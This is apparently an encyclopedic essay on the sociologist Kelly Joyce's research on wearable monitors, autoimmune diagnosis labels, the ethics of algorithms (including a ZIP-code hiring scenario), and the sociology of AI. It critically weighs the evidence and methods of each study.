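The word "medicalisation" fits these devices only loosely, because babies in intensive care and women giving birth in hospital with sensors on their abdomens are already patients. In hospital, the new garments would change how monitoring feels without bringing anything new under medical control. Home use seems to be the more serious worry, because it would extend medicine's reach. People tend to take off an uncomfortable device when they no longer need it, but they might wear a soft band for months.

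Joyce's evidence comes from people's expectations, and her statement that the two devices "will replace" the existing monitors was a forecast. According to the Drexel College of Medicine Alumni Magazine's *Drexel Medicine Meets Haute Tech* (2016), the bellyband team was still preparing a clinical trial with 20 pregnant patients that fall. Focus groups can show what attracts or worries people about a device they have yet to live with, but not whether a woman in labour finds the band friendly after ten hours or whether nurses trust its readings.

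Joyce was also studying a product that her own colleagues were making. A $799,577 National Science Foundation grant for developing smart textiles funded the article, and Joyce lists herself as senior personnel on it. She was later a co-investigator on two National Institutes of Health grants, one of $1,392,557 for textiles to prevent blood clots in deep veins and one of $1,038,686 for work on helping newborn babies to breathe. The electrical engineer Kapil Dandekar led all three projects. Working with the developers let Joyce study the devices while engineers could still change them. It also gave her a reason to be less critical of them, though her article on cosy surveillance does not promote them.

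### How patients use the word "autoimmune"

In autoimmune illnesses such as multiple sclerosis and lupus, the immune system attacks the body's healthy cells. Joyce had been giving talks since 2010 on how "autoimmune" became a medical category. In *Using autoimmune strategically* (2020), Joyce and Jeske turned to what the category does for patients, using in-depth interviews with 45 people who live with autoimmune illnesses.

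Doctors and medical researchers speak of "lumping" illnesses into broad categories and "splitting" them into narrow ones. Joyce and Jeske found that patients do both and choose between the labels strategically. Drexel News' *'But You Don't Look Sick?'* explains that the broad label can provide some continuity when a specific diagnosis changes or when symptoms do not match the tests. For example, a patient whose diagnosis changes can still tell her employer that she has an autoimmune illness. According to Patient Worthy's *Despite Advancements in Precision Medicine, We Also Need to Look at Disease*, patients also found the broad term easier to explain to relatives, and knew that the same specific illness can affect two people very differently.

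These patients wanted a medical label and had good uses for it. Their experience helps correct the literature on medicalisation, which can make such labels sound like something doctors impose on people. However, people who agree to be interviewed about living with an autoimmune illness have presumably already accepted the label. A study of this kind would tend to miss anyone who finds it too vague to help.

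Drexel University's *Living with Autoimmune Illnesses* draws on the research to suggest that doctors consider giving patients both a broad and a narrow label, at the first diagnosis and later on. Joyce also warned against dropping broad categories in the excitement over precision medicine, which tries to fit treatment to finer differences between patients. The suggestion is sensible and easy to carry out. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to compare how well patients who hear both labels and patients who hear only one understand their illness or cope with a change of diagnosis.

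In *Diagnosis and the practices of patienthood* (2023), Jeske, James and Joyce pointed out that sociologists usually study either how people get a diagnosis or how they live with an illness. That division works badly for autoimmune patients, who may live with an illness for years while their diagnosis keeps changing.

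## Research on algorithms and artificial intelligence

In October 2012, soon after arriving at Drexel, Joyce gave a talk called "The Ethics of Algorithms" at a conference in Copenhagen. An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem, such as sorting job applications. A grant of the same name, from the ethics program that Joyce had helped to run, began the next year. The studies and articles that followed deal with inequality, labour and the way engineers design software.

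### Two years among programmers

Joyce and Kristene Unsworth led a project funded by the National Science Foundation to study the people who write algorithms while they were still making decisions. The foundation's award summary describes this as going "upstream". Research on the ethics of computing had mostly looked at how finished systems affected people.

Gray (2018) reports in *NSF-Backed Study Investigates the Ethics of Algorithms* that the two of them and two graduate students spent two years with teams at three Philadelphia-area labs. They sat in on dozens of meetings, noting when ethical questions came up, and conducted more than 20 in-depth interviews. Joyce, Darfler and colleagues (2018) add in *Engaging STEM Ethics Education* that they interviewed every member of each lab, so they did not hear only from programmers who liked talking about ethics. But the labs had welcomed the study,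 so they may have been more interested in ethics than most labs.

Joyce admired the programmers' creativity. They valued speed, elegant code and modularity (writing code in reusable pieces), but gave less weight to anticipating problems with data about people, and often assumed that such data were complete and unbiased. This assumption is risky with health records, for example, because a doctor may enter the code for a disease that the insurer covers instead of the one the doctor suspects. A programmer who takes the record at face value would then mistake a billing decision for a diagnosis.

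The finding is plausible, but the 2018 article includes no quotations from the interviews and no indication of how often ethical questions came up in the meetings. It is mainly about teaching, the other half of the project.

### The hiring program that used ZIP codes

Three master's students, Kendall Darfler, Dalton George and Jason Ludwig, turned dilemmas from the fieldwork into six scenarios for computing students to discuss. One of them, *An Algorithm Discriminates* (Ludwig and Darfler 2017), is about Sandra, a software developer at a retailer called Emporia. Her boss wants a program that picks out sales applicants who are likely to stay in the job.

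Sandra analyses the records of current and past employees. The best predictor of how long people stay is their ZIP code (US postal code), probably because those who live near a store have a short commute. Her program recommends only applicants from ZIP codes less than a mile from a store. A year later, staff turnover has fallen by nearly 15%. The neighbourhoods near the stores are mostly white and middle class, and 92% of the new sales staff are white, although about 80% of the applicants are Black or Latino.

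The gap in hiring rates is even greater than the gap in the number of people hired. If 200 white people and 800 Black or Latino people apply, and Emporia hires 92 of the white applicants and eight of the others, it has hired 46% of the first group and 1% of the second. Under the "four-fifths rule", a group's hiring rate can be grounds for a discrimination case if it is less than four-fifths of another group's, which in this example is about 37%. The information scientist Solon Barocas explained the rule at a 2016 workshop that Joyce helped to organise, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF Workshop on Collaboration as Big Data Ethics* (2019).

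Sandra never gave the program anyone's race. Leaving out ZIP codes as well might not be enough, because other details on a résumé, such as a school's name, can also indicate where people live. Barocas calls these "redundant encodings".

Joyce and colleagues write that the developer in the story violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but they reach this conclusion too quickly. As Barocas summarised the law, an unequal effect counts as discrimination if it is unjustified and avoidable. Emporia could argue that long commutes make people quit. A court would then ask whether the company could have kept its staff in a way that excluded fewer applicants. Sandra thinks it could have, but the head of human resources refuses to change the program, which has done what he wanted.

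The story also contains two mistakes. Sandra uses principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few that capture most of the variation among them. On its own, it does not identify which measurements best predict something else, such as length of service. The story also lists people on lower incomes among the groups the Act protects, although the Act does not cover income. Neither mistake spoils the example, but computing students might well notice the first. It remained even though the project's technical consultant, Bill Mongan, reviewed the scenarios, according to *Ethics in Algorithms*, the web page of an introductory computer science course that uses them.

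The team tried the scenarios at five universities and revised them using 59 evaluations from students and teachers. Four of the six are now on the National Academy of Engineering's Online Ethics Center. From the evaluations, the team could judge whether a scenario was clear and provoked discussion, but not whether any student later behaved differently at work. Researchers could test this by giving a programming task with a hidden problem like Sandra's to students who had discussed the scenarios and students who had not, then comparing how many in each group noticed it.

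Even this would leave out the hardest part of Sandra's position, which is that her boss does not want to hear about the problem. Gray sees the absence of bosses and deadlines as an advantage of the classroom. It lets students think freely, but it also makes their discussions a poor guide to what they would do in a job.

### Why Joyce prefers mixed teams

Unsworth wanted programmers to take responsibility for the effects of their work. She said in Technical.ly's *Technologists must do better* (2016) that technologists cannot step back and say, "Not my problem." Philadelphia had funded an algorithm to predict which inmates would offend again, and she feared that it would reinforce racist practices.

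Joyce shared the worry but had a different solution. She thought programmers should learn to recognise the difficulties of data about people, but that projects should include people from several fields rather than require programmers to become experts in social science. She told Gray that universities were starting data science programs with computer scientists and mathematicians as the experts, and rarely included social scientists.

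Joyce and Susan Sterett of Virginia Tech invited computer scientists, engineers, social scientists and government officials to the 2016 workshop to discuss collaboration as a form of ethics. They argued that no single profession has all the necessary knowledge of the subject, the methods and the ethical problems. According to the National Science Foundation report, computer scientists may care more about speed and elegance than about whether the data are valid, while social scientists expect problems with data but "can't do the coding well".

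Andrew D'huyvetter, a local planner, gave one of the best examples at the workshop. Arlington County, Virginia, needed to know how many people worked there because the number affected its federal transport funding. The existing data sets missed some workers, and nobody could find out how many people were in the county's top-secret buildings. The county made its own estimate by combining employment data with mobile phone records and water use, since people at work flush toilets. A programmer who downloaded one of the official data sets might never have known that it missed some workers.

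This is a good argument for including people who know where the data come from, but it does not show that mixed teams build fairer algorithms. Nobody at the workshop reported a comparison of mixed and unmixed teams. Collaboration is also slow. The report recommends "slow data analytics" and states that good data require labour, time and money. A sociologist on the team would not necessarily have helped Sandra either, because she had already found the problem and explained it to someone with the power to fix it.

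### The call for a sociology of AI

Five years after the workshop, Joyce and seven co-authors set out a research agenda in *Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* (Joyce, Smith-Doerr et al., 2021). The co-authors included Susan Bell, a colleague at Drexel, and Safiya Umoja Noble, who had written a book on racism in search engines. Joyce and her co-authors reviewed sociological research on the politics of algorithms, data and code, and on how people shape AI by using it. They argued that other disciplines often have a "thin understanding of the social" and concentrate on changing individuals.

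According to Storz in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Requires the Guidance of Sociology*, Joyce's central concern was that data about people are almost always also data about inequality. Joyce gave ZIP codes as an example. Because American cities are segregated, ZIP codes often indicate race and class as well as location, though a programmer may think of them as neutral. Similarly, if health records show that patients on one treatment recover better than patients on another, the reason may be that they are richer rather than that the treatment is better.

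Data may well almost always be connected with inequality, but that does not make every use of the data unfair. A doctor needs a patient's age to choose a dose, even though age is related to income. Fairness depends in part on what decision the data will influence and whom a mistake would harm.

Joyce also told Storz that AI systems treat correlations as causes and so "do not create new futures" but repeat existing inequalities. Sandra's story shows that a program can repeat inequalities even when it identifies a real cause. Long commutes probably do make people leave, so the program may have been right about that and still have shut out most Black and Latino applicants. Emporia could have used the same finding to reduce inequality, by paying for travel or offering shifts that suited people who lived further away.

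This is also the best reason to prefer structural change to correcting individual bias. Joyce complains that engineers and ethicists in the technology industry try to deal with inequality by removing personal prejudice and improving sensitivity training. Sandra was not prejudiced, and no training could have changed where people lived or given her authority over the head of human resources. A rule requiring companies to check whom their hiring software excludes might have worked better, but someone would still have to carry out the check and care about the result. Sandra found the problem because she looked at who was getting the jobs, the kind of habit Joyce tries to teach with her scenarios.

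"Structural change" can mean anything from such a rule to ending residential segregation. Sociologists who recommend it need to say which change they mean and what evidence there is that it would work.

### Should sociologists lead?

The 2021 article concludes that sociologists "should play a leading role in the imagining and shaping of AI futures" because they can identify how inequality is part of every area of society and point to ways of changing it. But being good at identifying inequality does not make sociologists good at reducing it, and other people can identify it too.

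Barocas, an information scientist, explained at the workshop that a program using distance from work to predict who will quit is likely to introduce bias, because distance is related to race. Ludwig and Darfler's scenario describes the same problem, and the only further reading it recommends is a law review article by Barocas and Andrew Selbst. So one of the clearest examples in the sociologists' case draws a good deal on the work of people outside sociology. This counts against the stronger claim in the University of Pennsylvania's *Benjamin Shestakofsky’s co-authored article on the sociology of AI published in Socius* that sociology is "uniquely suited" to this kind of research.

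Joyce had earlier argued for mixed teams because no single field knows enough. The conclusion that sociologists should have "a leading role" is reasonable and fits that argument if it means they should be one of several groups with real influence, but it conflicts with the argument if it means they should direct the others.

In August 2022, three months after Joyce's plenary on ageing and AI, the same eight authors published *Five Big Ideas About AI* in the magazine *Contexts* (Hoffman, Joyce and colleagues, 2022). The article explained to a wider audience what was distinctive about the new sociology of AI.

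Joyce and one of the eight, Taylor Cruz, then edited a special collection for *Socius*, the journal that had published the call. In their introduction, *A Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* (Joyce and Cruz, 2024), they ask sociologists to examine the hype about AI and how organisations come to adopt it, study how AI and social life shape each other, and look for structural changes that would make AI more equitable.

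The contents list from ASA SKAT, the American Sociological Association section that Joyce had chaired, shows the range of topics. Mira Vale wrote about the ethics of AI in digital psychiatry, Crystal Peoples and two co-authors compared facial recognition programs with hand-coded images, and Tina Law and Leslie McCall proposed an agenda for research on AI policy. Sociologists already have good methods for the first two tasks, but the third is harder because showing that a change makes AI more equitable usually means trying it and measuring the results.

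In *Field Theory*, Alondra Nelson (2026), who was acting director of the White House science office under President Biden, makes a similar case for the social sciences as a whole. She asks researchers to renew their theories of technology, to study AI itself, and to judge how far they can use it as a research tool. Her essay cites two articles from Joyce and Cruz's collection, including Law and McCall's. Like Joyce, Nelson wants social scientists to influence AI systems before they become entrenched, and she says these questions "cannot be left to technologists alone".

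Nelson's claim that few other fields are better placed to answer the most important questions is easier to defend than the 2021 claim. In the essay, Nelson also imagines social scientists working with engineers, artists and the communities that AI affects. Nelson has worked this way, joining a journalist and a technologist to test five chatbots on questions about US elections. They found that the chatbots routinely gave inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers.

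### Engineers who make music software

In *Opening the Black Box of AI*, Erbay and Joyce (2025) argue that sociologists have mostly studied the effects of AI and neglected how people make it. The article comes from Borabay Erbay's doctoral thesis. Erbay gathered the data and drafted the text, while Joyce helped to design the study, interpret the results and revise the article.

Erbay interviewed 20 engineers in the northeastern United States who were developing algorithms that compose music. Fifteen were academics and five worked in the private sector. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Erbay also did fieldwork at conferences and workshops on AI and music.

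When Erbay asked what algorithmic bias was, 14 of the 20 engineers gave a technical answer. One called it a deviation from what the programmer expects, which might make the result slower or less accurate. Asked whether this description was technical or social, the engineer said "Technical" and asked whether sociologists could code. Erbay and Joyce see such answers as evidence of a worldview that leaves out the social side of AI. But "bias" is also a standard statistical term for systematic error, so engineers who use it that way may still care about unfairness. When Erbay pressed the engineers about inequality, they said that data from humans would always be biased because humans are biased.

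Fifteen of the 20 engineers began a project by asking generative AI, usually ChatGPT, to write some code, and all of them used ChatGPT to find errors. Their main reason was to save time. One company owner said that "nobody codes from scratch anymore". All 20 said they did not know how ChatGPT worked. The article was submitted to the journal in April 2024, so these figures are already old.

None of the engineers trained their algorithms on their own data. Most used the Lakh dataset, a free collection of 176,581 music files in MIDI, a format that stores instructions for playing notes instead of recorded sound. None of them knew who had made the datasets they used, whether musicians had been involved, or whether there were copyright problems. This is the article's most useful finding, because interviews are a good way to learn what people know about their materials. It also raises the question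 of whether musicians received any money for their work. When Erbay asked, one engineer replied that there was no money in the music business and that he was not getting paid either.

Erbay and Joyce interpret this with actor-network theory, which Joyce had touched on in *Magnetic Appeal*. In this theory, even a speed bump is an "actor" because it makes drivers slow down, although it has no intentions. ChatGPT and the Lakh dataset are likewise actors in making music software, since the engineers would have produced something different without them. Critics object that the theory neglects power. Erbay and Joyce try to fix this by adding capitalism and imperialism to the network, and conclude that the finished software reproduces the values of both.

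They regard efficiency as one of capitalism's founding values. They argue that engineers who want efficiency use ChatGPT and ready-made data without asking what values these contain, and then hope to sell the results as background music for shops and streaming services. Some of the interviews do show commercial motives. One teaching assistant wanted to sell to big companies because his university paid him too little.

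Wanting to save time is weak evidence of capitalism's influence, because someone writing free software as a hobby would also like to find errors quickly. To separate the influence of the market from the ordinary wish to finish a job, Erbay and Joyce would need a comparison group, such as engineers who make music software with no plan to sell it. Erbay chose the 20 engineers for their expertise, which is sensible for exploring a new subject, but such a small, specialised group cannot represent AI engineers in general.

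The argument about imperialism has a similar gap. All 20 engineers said that their algorithms worked best with Western music, which makes up most of the available data. Erbay and Joyce connect this with the way colonial powers used instruments and music schools to spread their own culture. One engineer gave a simpler explanation. Much Eastern music is microtonal (it uses smaller intervals than those between neighbouring piano keys), which makes it "difficult to annotate as data".

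Both explanations may be partly right. MIDI numbers its notes like the keys of a piano, so a pitch that falls between two keys needs extra instructions. A format designed around Western instruments therefore makes other music harder to encode, even for people who don't want to favour the West. That would be an example of an old design decision affecting later technology. Engineers in the northeastern United States might have chosen Western music anyway, so to show that imperialism was responsible, Erbay and Joyce would have to compare them with engineers in, say, Turkey or India, and find out why nobody had paid for the extra work.

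The article also describes two machine learning methods incorrectly. It describes reinforcement learning as training under human supervision, but in reinforcement learning a program tries different actions and adjusts according to the rewards it receives, often without human supervision. It describes deep learning as training on large amounts of labelled data, but deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and the data need not be labelled. Engineers often combine the two methods. These mistakes do not affect the engineers' comments on ChatGPT or the Lakh dataset, but they are awkward in an article about opening the black box of AI. A co-author from computer science would probably have caught them, which supports Joyce's earlier recommendation of mixed teams.
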